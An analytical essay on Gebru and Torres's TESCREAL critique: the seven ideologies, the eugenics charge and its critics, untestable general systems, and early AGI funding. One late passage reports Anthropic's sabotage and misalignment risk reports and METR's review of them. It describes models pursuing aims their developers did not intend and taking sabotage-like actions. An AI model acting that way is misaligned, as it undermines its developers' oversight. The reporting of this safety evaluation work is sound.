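# The TESCREAL critique: Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AGI and who sets the AI agenda

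## What Gebru and Torres argue, and the seven ideologies they name

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres use it to name what they regard as a single movement, with followers among the founders and funders of the leading AI companies. In "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, they argue that the seven ideologies descend from the eugenics movement and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that this race harms already marginalized people. Critics dispute that the seven ideologies form a single movement, that they descend from eugenics, and that they have the influence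 Gebru and Torres claim.

AGI means, roughly, an AI system that can do most or all intellectual tasks, but its builders agree on little beyond that. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, defines it as a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person. Gebru and Torres compare these and two other definitions, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online companion to their paper.

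### The two authors

Gebru studied algorithmic bias before turning to the ideologies behind AGI. She and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and reported in "Gender Shades" (2018) that the programs erred far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Gebru also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that works to bring more Black people into the field, and led an Ethical AI team at Google until December 2020, when, according to The Markup, the company fired her.

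The dispute at Google concerned a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, which Gebru and her co-authors likened to "stochastic parrots". According to the encyclopedia entry *Timnit Gebru*, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that she had submitted the paper without waiting for internal review, and that the reviewers thought it ignored too much relevant work. Managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who the reviewers were and what they had written, and warned that if she wasn't told, she would discuss a departure date with her manager. Google then ended her employment. She went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to counter the large technology companies' hold on AI research.

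In a 2023 public conversation with Torres, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled a story she had heard more than ten years earlier. At an effective altruism conference, the investor Peter Thiel had called AI the most important thing to work on. An attendee told her the reasoning was that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighs everything else, because so many people could live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but she could ignore it then because few people in her field took people who held such views seriously. By 2023 they were funding some of the field's biggest companies, and she felt that they were "preventing me from doing my job".

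Before becoming a critic, Torres spent about a decade working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Much of that work concerned AI safety. At the Truthdig event, they gave three reasons for leaving the movement. They had begun to read scholars who were not white men, whose work made the movement's picture of the future look impoverished. They had studied population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, and found the arguments for longtermism weaker than they had hoped. They had also read the history of utopian movements that turned violent. Torres said many of those movements combined a vision of utopia with broadly utilitarian reasoning, in which a good enough end can justify almost any means, and longtermism seemed to them to do the same. Torres published a history of Western thought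 about human extinction in 2023.

### How the term arose

Gebru approached Torres with the idea of a paper about eugenics and the AGI movement. The draft soon became unmanageable. To discuss the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expected a technological "singularity", knew the leading modern cosmist well, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. They had to give similar explanations for other people, so they used the acronym as shorthand.

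Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL to the public in a thread in March 2023. By May, Gebru was using it too. People of Color in Tech (2023) quoted a tweet in which she wrote that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had begun to warn about "rogue AI", had aligned himself "with the #TESCREAL bundle". In June, Torres explained the term at length in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay for the online magazine Truthdig. Torres wrote there that "I coined the term" and that it came from a then-unpublished paper with Gebru, but DAIR's *TESCREAL* page credits the coinage to both.

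The essay defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways. The first definition is a person who endorses most or all of the bundle. The second is much broader and covers anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Torres's examples include Bostrom, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had the word in his Twitter profile for a while.

The paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf described the process as unusual and deliberately supportive. He said that earlier reviewers elsewhere had objected that some of the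 papers were too negative about the AI community or generalized too much about people, and he thought those objections were mistaken.

### The seven ideologies

The letters follow, roughly, the order in which the ideologies appeared.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957, when he wrote that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself." The modern movement dates from the late 1980s. Transhumanists hope for "posthumans" who live in good health indefinitely and think far better than anyone alive now.

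Extropianism was the first organized form of modern transhumanism, and it was libertarian. It began in 1988 with Max More and Tom Morrow, who founded the Extropy Institute. More used "extropy", a made-up opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Extropians believed these could grow without limit if free individuals and markets, rather than governments, steered the future. The movement is mostly defunct, but Torres includes it in the acronym because its members and values carried over into later groups.

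Singularitarianism takes its name from the Singularity, a moment when technology changes too fast for humans to understand. In the best-known version, an AI system repeatedly improves its own design, leading to a runaway "intelligence explosion". An Extropian named Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991, and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its widest audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he predicted the Singularity would come in 2045.

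Cosmism extends the same hopes to the whole universe. Russian thinkers of the late nineteenth century used the name first, but Gebru and Torres mean the modern form, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel laid out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Goertzel, who popularized the phrase "artificial general intelligence", expects humans to merge with technology, copy their minds into computers, spread to the stars and eventually practise "spacetime engineering".

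Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and has little to do with the older philosophical doctrine of that name. Rationalists hold that human reasoning is full of biases that people can train themselves out of, with probability theory as the main tool. Torres's favourite illustration is a choice Yudkowsky posed between one person suffering fifty years of torture and an unimaginably large number of people each feeling a barely noticeable irritation in the eye. Yudkowsky, whose slogan for this kind of reasoning was "shut up and multiply", argued that the torture is the lesser evil because enough tiny discomforts add up to more suffering.

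Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. It became organized in 2011, when the Centre for Effective Altruism opened in Oxford around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and its first concern was global poverty. Effective altruists often argue that a person may do more good by taking a highly paid job on Wall Street and giving the money away than by working for a charity. They call this practice "earning to give". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), written from a critical standpoint, adds that most practitioners want such calculations to be impartial, as in utilitarianism.

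Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that it is the most important one. The word dates from 2017, though Bostrom had published the central idea in 2003. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2019), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argued that people evaluating an action can often ignore its effects over the first 100, or even 1,000, years.

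That claim rests on an expected-value calculation. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> future people, most of them digital minds living in computer simulations. If a project lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup>, which is far too small to measure, its expected benefit would be 10<sup>58</sup> × 10<sup>−40</sup>, or 10<sup>18</sup> lives. About 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today, so by this calculation the project would be worth several hundred million times as much as saving all of them. The calculation assumes that a possible future life counts as much as an actual present one, and that even the tiniest probabilities should be taken at face value.

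Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it, because longtermism combines the hopes of the other six ideologies into one moral theory. Torres also argues that longtermism explains the preoccupation with AGI, since in the longtermist view, whether the 10<sup>58</sup> lives ever exist depends on people getting AGI right.

### The two waves of eugenics

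*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes how Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenics began with the English scientist Francis Galton, who published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Its supporters wanted to improve "human stock" by controlling who had children. They encouraged people with traits they considered desirable to have more (positive eugenics) and prevented people they considered "unfit" from having any (negative eugenics). Both methods would take many generations to work.

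Many places enforced negative eugenics by law. In *AI and Esoteric Fascism*, Bjarnason quotes the paper's passage on California, which began forcibly sterilizing people in 1909 and whose programme the Nazis later used as a template for "racial hygiene". California stopped in 1979, and Gebru and Torres date the decline of first-wave eugenics to the 1970s.

Gebru and Torres use "second-wave eugenics" to mean later efforts to improve human traits through genetic and other technology. Genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation, without managing who marries whom. Second-wave advocates also generally leave the decision to individuals or parents, whereas earlier eugenicists looked to the state. Philosophers often call this "liberal eugenics". Jaiswal dates the second wave to the 1990s. Torres, at the Truthdig event, traced it to the genetic engineering of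 the 1970s and placed the rise of modern transhumanism, its main expression, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Defenders of second-wave eugenics say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

### The argument

Gebru and Torres begin by asking, "What ideologies are driving the race to attempt to build AGI?" To answer this, they draw on the writings of leading figures in the movement, investigative journalism about projects and the money that connects them, and work on eugenics and transhumanism by historians and other scholars. They make four main claims.

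1. The seven ideologies belong together. Torres describes them as one entity that stretches from the late 1980s to the present, with shared origins, overlapping membership and a common vision of the future that is part paradise and part apocalypse. Both the "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and the accelerationists, who want it as soon as possible, fall inside the bundle, because in Torres's view they want the same future and disagree mainly about the odds of surviving the attempt.

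2. The bundle descends from eugenics and keeps its discriminatory attitudes. The line of descent runs through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed; Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres write that the attitudes "that animated first-wave eugenics are pervasive within the TESCREAL community", and they count its interest in IQ as part of the inheritance.

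3. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google invest in order to make money, but told Hendrix that profit is "only half of the picture", or less, because the founders of the leading laboratories took the goal itself from the movement. Without the ideologies, Torres added, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". Torres could not remember whether that last statement was in the paper.

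4. The race harms marginalized groups and concentrates power, while the language of safety shields it from accountability. The harms include exploited labour, environmental damage and the failures of what the authors call unscoped systems, which have no defined task against which anyone could test their safety. Companies that present AGI as a safety problem, they argue, get to pose as guardians of humanity's future while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

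Gebru and Torres's third claim is that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI, but they concede that some of the people who want to build it do not hold these ideologies. Many researchers may not realize how close their work is to the movement, and some have never heard of it. Globaia takes the third claim to be about the people who set the goals of the race "and write its cheques".

Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers give up on building a system for everything and work on "well-defined, well-scoped systems that prioritize people's safety". Burrell, the co-editor of the special issue, read this as a call to return to ordinary engineering, in which people start from a problem in some domain and build a tool for it. Her example was a system that only diagnoses disease, which its makers would have a much better chance of understanding and controlling. She also declined to propose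 a rival utopia, saying "We're not playing that game".

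## Do the seven ideologies belong together, and do they descend from eugenics?

Gebru and Torres give four grounds for grouping the seven ideologies: common origins, overlapping membership, a shared vision of paradise and apocalypse, and shared attitudes to intelligence and race. How much these grounds prove depends on what "bundle" means. It could mean a social network, in which people know, employ and fund one another, or a set of shared assumptions about minds, technology and the future. It could also mean a doctrine whose parts imply one another, so that accepting transhumanism, for example, commits a person to longtermism. Critics mostly attack the idea of a single doctrine, while much of Torres's evidence concerns the social network.

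### The grounds for grouping

The evidence for a network is good. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym? Read this*, a later essay defending the term, Torres traces the bundle back to the Extropians. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, the two most influential singularitarians, both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky went on to found Rationalism and hired Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, to work at his Singularity Institute. Bostrom collaborated with Yudkowsky, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nick Beckstead, whom Torres counts as longtermism's other founder, was an early effective altruist and active on LessWrong. In Truthdig, Torres compared the result to suburban sprawl, a cluster of towns with no clear borders between them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between AI ethicists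 and AI safety researchers, more cautiously describes "distinct but overlapping communities".

Effective altruism fits this lineage least well. Torres says it emerged from Rationalism, but it first organized in Oxford around global poverty, a cause with no obvious roots in Extropianism. Torres includes it mainly because, Torres argues, nobody can understand longtermism without it. That reason concerns what effective altruism led to and leaves its origins open.

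The story of utopia and apocalypse is evidence of shared assumptions. In Jaiswal's summary of the paper, transhumanists have talked of "paradise-engineering", and the bundle holds that AGI with the right values could solve all our problems, while the "default outcome" without those values is "doom". Many of the people who give this warning still think the benefits are worth the risk. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, argues that the threat of apocalypse itself spurs members of the bundle to develop AGI first.

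None of this adds up to a doctrine. Someone can want much longer lives for people now alive without giving any weight to people not yet born, while someone else can care about future people and hope that they will be ordinary humans. Torres's broad definition of a TESCREAList, anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies, blurs the difference between sharing a doctrine and having some other connection, because a link could be a belief, a donation or a friendship.

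### Five cases

Nick Bostrom, whose many ties to these ideologies helped prompt the acronym, fits the TESCREAL label on any reading. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and his early work is the best evidence that some of the ideologies depend on one another. In an interview with R.U. Sirius, a former editor of a transhumanist magazine, Torres pointed out that existential risk at first meant "anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilization" (*TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, 2023). On that definition, anyone who wants to reduce existential risk has to want a posthuman civilization.

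Eliezer Yudkowsky fits almost as well. He connects more of the groups than anyone except perhaps Bostrom, and he shares both the hope and the fear. When someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough should survive to rebuild the population, since then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". But he wants AI development stopped for now, so belonging to the bundle does not commit a person to building AGI soon.

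Marc Andreessen is harder to classify. A reader of Torres's later essay interpreted his use of the label on Twitter as an attempt, later abandoned, to reclaim an insult. He certainly shares the ideologies' hopes, and has written that AI could help people achieve interstellar travel, but it is less clear that he is a longtermist. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reads him as one because he wrote that slowing AI down will cost lives and that such preventable deaths are "a form of murder". But the causes of death he listed were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, which all kill people today, so his argument doesn't depend on the far future mattering.

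An effective altruist who funds only malaria nets belongs to one of the seven movements and may know people in the others, but doesn't need an opinion about AGI, posthumans or the far future to fund nets. This donor doesn't endorse "most or all" of the bundle, and is linked to a second ideology only if belonging to effective altruism counts as a link to longtermism. If it does, the TESCREAL label covers people who reject nearly everything Torres objects to.

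The TESCREAL label can be applied broadly, as Yoshua Bengio's case shows. In a tweet quoted by People of Color in Tech, Gebru placed him with the bundle because he had written about "rogue AI" and had prominently cited people like Bostrom. Neither shows that he wants a posthuman future or belongs to any of the seven movements. He had accepted that AI might escape human control, and had cited people who argued this before him. If that is enough, then everyone who takes the risk seriously is in the bundle, and the claim that the bundle is behind the worry becomes true by definition. Gebru may not have meant the tweet as a considered classification, but the published definitions don't clearly rule out classifying Bengio this way.

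### Three objections to the label

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, objected in the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They think the critics, like conspiracy theorists, have turned several philosophies into one toxic movement with a cabal of Silicon Valley elites behind it. They say each philosophy has a progressive wing, which the label hides by grouping democratic socialists such as Hughes with libertarians who want something quite different from the same technologies. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the complaints about the elites, but they fear that wholesale condemnation will stop the left from thinking about future technology at all. They were still making this argument in an episode of Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

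The term "conspiracy theory" seems too strong. Such theories allege secret coordination, but the jobs, offices and mailing lists Torres describes are documented. Some effective altruists defended Torres on this point, replying that almost every label in the acronym fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky and that grouping opponents in an unflattering way is ordinary politics.

The complaint about hidden differences is stronger, and Torres partly accepts it. When Sirius brought up the liberals and leftists he had met among transhumanists, Torres replied, "I recognize and affirm that", and named Hughes as an example, but considered his influence minor compared with Bostrom's. Torres explained that the term was supposed to capture a techno-utopian vision and "to gesture at the worst aspects" of the movements. That is a reasonable use for a word, but if Torres chose it to pick out the worst aspects, we can't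 infer much about the rest of the people in those movements from the bad views it covers.

The writer Ozy Brennan concedes more in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan points out that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can have their argument only because they agree on so much else. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will greatly shape the future, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats would look much alike to a medieval peasant, since both believe in elections and in the right to criticize rulers. We call that common ground "liberal democracy", and Brennan thinks an outsider to Silicon Valley could likewise use a name for what people there take for granted.

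Brennan objects that Torres mistakes these shared premises for a creed, and writes as if everyone who believes one part believes the rest. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Effective altruists call it "getting off the crazy train" when someone follows an argument until its conclusions become too strange and then stops. Brennan adds that much of the disagreement is about facts. A person who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years has reason enough to worry without a calculation involving 10<sup>58</sup> future people. Brennan offers examples rather than numbers, but a few real examples are enough to show that people can hold some of these beliefs without the others.

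David Wood, a former smartphone executive, offers himself as such an example in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, where he writes "I'm a T but not an L". He is a transhumanist and a singularitarian but not a longtermist, and he focuses on preventing catastrophes that would kill people alive today. He agrees with longtermists that humanity would still have a future after a disaster that killed 90 per cent of people, but not after one that killed everyone. He denies that this difference justifies neglecting anyone alive now.

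Wood refutes the idea that the seven ideologies form a single doctrine. But he lends some support to the idea that they share assumptions, because he predicts that technology will bring "either global destruction or a paradise-like sustainable superabundance", which is very nearly the story of utopia and apocalypse that Gebru and Torres describe. He also identifies with two of the seven ideologies, so he is a TESCREAList by Torres's broad definition, even though he rejects the one that Torres considers the most dangerous.

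### Doomers and accelerationists

Torres answers such objections by arguing that the people in the bundle want the same future. In the later essay, Torres makes this case through an imaginary party in Silicon Valley. One guest wants a superintelligence that will let people upload their minds and live forever. Another is content for AI systems to replace humanity, whatever values those systems have. A third wants to halt research until we know how to give AI human values. Despite these disagreements, all of them want to build a superintelligence eventually, expect the Singularity soon, and hope that conscious posthumans will colonize the universe. Torres regards their differences as "relatively small variations" on one vision.

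The guests are fictional, so the party illustrates the claim but can't prove it. Other observers' names for the outlook are better evidence. The astrophysicist Adam Becker writes of an "ideology of technological salvation", and the media critic Douglas Rushkoff of "The Mindset". Richard Hanania, a far-right commentator who hates the word TESCREAL, prefers "Tech Right" but, according to Torres, agrees about which strands of thought feed into it. Several people with different politics have apparently noticed a common outlook, but most of their names for it would still fit if one or two of the seven ideologies were left out.

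The variations are also large, and include whether anyone now alive survives and whether governments should stop AI research. They look like details only when measured against the whole future of the universe, a longtermist standard that Torres rejects. According to *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), longtermism can motivate warnings about existential risk, but it can also make AGI seem necessary for humanity's long-term future. We therefore can't infer much about what someone wants done about AI this year from their hope for a posthuman civilization among the stars.

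It is also unclear how many people have the dream. Torres writes, without offering a survey, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, including many who never use the word. A reader of the essay, also without a survey, guessed 5 to 10 per cent of adults there and less than 20 per cent of technology workers.

Torres openly acknowledges that the term is an accusation as well as a description. According to the essay, Torres and Gebru introduced it for people they see as "deeply problematic (racist, sexist, etc.) and dangerous". That accusation depends heavily on the link with eugenics.

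### The eugenics argument

In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres called longtermism "eugenics on steroids". The argument behind this has four premises: Julian Huxley, a leading eugenicist, developed transhumanism; the other six ideologies descend from it; eugenic attitudes persist in them; and the desire for AGI grows out of those attitudes.

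The facts about Huxley are correct, but the organized movement began three decades after he popularized the word "transhumanism", and Torres's later essay traces everything else in the bundle to the Extropians. Tracing the descent back to Huxley therefore requires showing that the Extropians took their ideas from him, not just the word. Bostrom instead describes transhumanism as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. The two accounts are compatible, since Huxley was himself a prominent humanist.

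The case for descent varies in strength among the other six ideologies. It is convincing for Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, which Torres regards as mere variations of transhumanism, and reasonable for Rationalism because of Yudkowsky. Longtermism has mixed origins, and the case is weak for effective altruism.

The evidence that these attitudes persisted starts with the Extropians' mailing list. Globaia reports that the paper cites messages from 1996 in which leading figures ranked races by "intelligence", while other members worried that the media would brand transhumanists as racists and neo-Nazis. Bostrom sent an email to the list that year, using a racial slur and claiming that Black people were "more stupid" than white people. Torres found the email, and Bostrom apologized in 2023. By Torres's account, he apologized for the slur but did not retract the claim about race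 and intelligence. Bostrom said the email did not represent his views, then or now.

Some of the evidence is more recent. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children for so long that civilization lost the talent it depends on. Gebru and Torres also point to support in the community for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism. They quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people. People with an IQ below 120 lost points, those who worked on poverty or climate change scored low, and those who worked on AI scored highest.

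These examples matter because several involve leaders or central institutions. But Gebru and Torres say in their abstract that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Quotations from prominent people, several of them from one mailing list in the 1990s, cannot show how common these attitudes are. For example, someone who took up effective altruism in 2015 to fight malaria had probably never heard of the Extropians.

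Interest in IQ is ambiguous evidence too. A community can be snobbish about intelligence without believing that races differ in it, or that anyone should be kept from having children. PELTIV ranked people by their expected usefulness to a cause, which is elitist and rather unpleasant but has nothing to do with heredity. The dysgenic worry is different because it is about who has children, which is what worried first-wave eugenicists.

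The last premise links eugenics to AGI. Gebru and Torres describe a "quest to create a superior being akin to a machine-god" and trace it to eugenic ideals. Goertzel is their best case. According to Globaia, he set out to build "transhuman AGI", which Gebru and Torres take to mean a successor to humanity rather than a tool. On that view, AGI is the next stage in improving the species. But eugenics was about heredity, which computer programs don't have, so the connection requires stretching "eugenics" to cover any attempt to create superior beings. The stretched sense fits people who hope to merge with machines or hand the world over to them, but not OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about doing economically valuable work.

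### Origins and present attitudes

Even if every step of the ideologies' descent from eugenics were true, it wouldn't follow that they are wrong or harmful. Judging an idea by its origin is a mistake known as the genetic fallacy. Galton developed the statistical method of correlation while studying heredity, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason.

Grouping ideas together can mislead in a similar way. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, imagines an opponent of democracy who groups fascism, communism and democracy under the name "Demotism", meaning rule by the people, and then points out that Demotism has killed a great many people. His history might be accurate, but it shows nothing about democracy. Defenders of the seven ideologies can also trace the origins of their critics' views. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that what Gebru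 and Torres say about millenarianism echoes theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If a view could be discredited by its ancestry, that would count against Gebru and Torres too.

Gebru and Torres can reply that their charge concerns present attitudes, which they say "remain widespread", and that the history explains how they arose. That reply is fair, and it clears them of the fallacy. But it means their charge rests almost entirely on evidence about what people in these movements believe now. Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society adds little to that evidence, though such history can give an investigator a reason to look for racism in a movement.

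### Coercion and choice

The word "eugenics" covers both a state that sterilizes people against their will and a couple who choose between embryos. Defenders of second-wave eugenics argue that coercion is what made the first wave an atrocity, and that a person who takes a drug to think faster coerces nobody. If "eugenics" means any attempt to improve human traits, then transhumanism is eugenics more or less by definition, and some of its defenders would agree. But in that sense the word no longer implies forced sterilization or racial hygiene, so Gebru and Torres need a further argument to link transhumanism to those practices.

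One such argument is that choice can't be kept separate from coercion. Torres told Sirius that editing embryos to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible in some circumstances, but the worry is that allowing therapy could lead to enhancement, and then somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement. Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* describes companies that now offer parents cleverer children. Nobody forces parents to buy, but the companies have chosen the trait and how to measure it. Their predictions also generalize from a skewed sample, because genetic studies include far too few people from Africa, the most genetically diverse continent.

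Bostrom's writing shows why someone might want to cross the line between free choice and coercion. His dysgenic worry concerns the average intelligence of a whole population, which free choices may not move in the direction anyone wants. Someone who believed civilization was at stake would have a reason to care how other people's choices turned out. Bostrom himself did not conclude that anybody should be forced. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he briefly considered selective breeding as a way to raise intelligence, noted the political and moral obstacles, and set it aside because he expected biotechnology to achieve the same result sooner.

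## Do these ideologies drive the race to build AGI?

In their abstract, Gebru and Torres call AGI "an imagined system with more intelligence than anything we have ever seen". They argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but can't properly test an undefined one for safety. Yet many people in AI treat building AGI as a goal that needs no defence. Gebru and Torres conclude that the TESCREAL ideologies, rather than engineering considerations, explain this. Their conclusion follows only if general systems are untestable and nothing more ordinary explains why people want to build them.

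### Testing a system that has no set task

A safety test normally checks how well a system does a specific job. The makers of a program that looks for tumours in breast scans can specify which scanners and patients it suits, count the tumours it misses, and compare its record with that of radiologists. An unscoped system has no specific job, so its makers can't list the situations it will meet or tell how many of them their tests cover. Good results on one task also give little evidence of how well it will do another.

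Gebru and Torres's example is Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in November 2022. Meta wrote in its white paper that the model could "store, combine and reason" about scientific knowledge, as quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *The Purpose of a System is What it Does*. According to Globaia, Meta advertised that it could summarize academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, some of it antisemitic and some about eating crushed glass. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

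Galactica is better evidence of a careless release than of an untestable system. Users found the failures by typing in requests, and Meta's staff could have done the same before the release. But they could not have known when they had tested enough, because nobody can design a complete test for a claim as open-ended as "and more".

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without tracing a history of ideologies. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) use the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, which makes the postponed work harder. They count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model can do and performance that surprises people. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025) argues for specialized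 systems, drawing on fields that include computer security and the robustness of machine learning, and criticizes AI developers for lagging behind good practice in safety engineering.

Developers can reply that they can test for particular dangers without a full list of uses, such as by checking whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Buyers can also test a general system for one use, as a hospital might before it lets a chatbot draft discharge letters. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) gives a reason to test this way, since a system's social impact depends largely on where and how people deploy it. But the paper found no consensus on how to evaluate social impact, and noted that developers often rely on tests built in-house.

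Anthropic's risk reports show how far testing for particular dangers has come. They partly concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though it said the existing evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating.

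Outsiders check some of this work. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research, then revised its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also reviewed the pilot report the year before.

Companies and outside groups now regularly test general systems for specific dangers, so "cannot be tested" is too strong. But the ratings still depend heavily on judgement, and Anthropic thought the same evidence could support either of two ratings. Tests for three dangers also reveal little about a fourth. Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can yet certify a general system as safe in the way that engineers certify a bridge.

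### Who paid for the first AGI companies

The ambition to build a thinking machine is older than any organized transhumanist movement. In 1955, John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field of artificial intelligence, and they hoped for machines capable of the most advanced human thought. When grand promises failed, funding and interest collapsed in periods known as "AI winters", and researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for decades. In 2007, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the first book on AGI, a name suggested by the computer scientist Shane Legg. Contributors to the book remarked that general intelligence was still an unpopular subject, partly because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, Murray's 1994 book with Richard Herrnstein about IQ.

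Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis won an investment from Thiel at Thiel's California mansion after that year's Singularity Summit. Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder whom Globaia lists among the Rationalists. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

At the Truthdig event, Gebru described what happened next as a cycle. The sale to Google alarmed Musk and others, who founded OpenAI in 2015 to build AGI for everyone's benefit. After Microsoft put billions into OpenAI, Musk signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and within months started his own company, xAI. Gebru disagrees with the many people who call Musk inconsistent. She thinks he has been "super consistent", because he warns of an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading AGI company. If her account is right, rivalry explains Musk's part in the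 race at least as well as ideology does.

OpenAI's founding donors, who included Musk, Thiel and Altman, pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI has since said that donations to its nonprofit came to about $130 million in all. Nearly a quarter of that was a $30 million grant in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation aligned with effective altruism.

Former OpenAI vice-presidents founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within a year. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research supplied $500 million of this. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was an effective altruist who had taken up earning to give. According to Longterm Wiki, Tallinn led an earlier funding round of $124 million and invests in AI companies mainly to "have a voice of concern from the inside".

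Some of the other links are weaker. Open Philanthropy gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI, but Globaia's list of "where the money went" puts it under xAI. The list also includes more than $1.6 million from Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute, though Yudkowsky now wants AI development stopped.

### Did the ideologies start the race?

Torres made the causal claim more forcefully in *TESCREAL*, a later entry for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Society*, writing that the race "emerged out of" the movement and that techno-utopian ideologies have "inspired, launched, sustained, and accelerated" it. These are four different claims. An ideology could have started the race without sustaining it now. It could also supply the reasons that companies give in public while they act for other reasons. Data & Society's profile of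 the philosopher, *Émile P. Torres*, is a little more cautious and gives the ideologies "an integral role", which leaves room for other causes.

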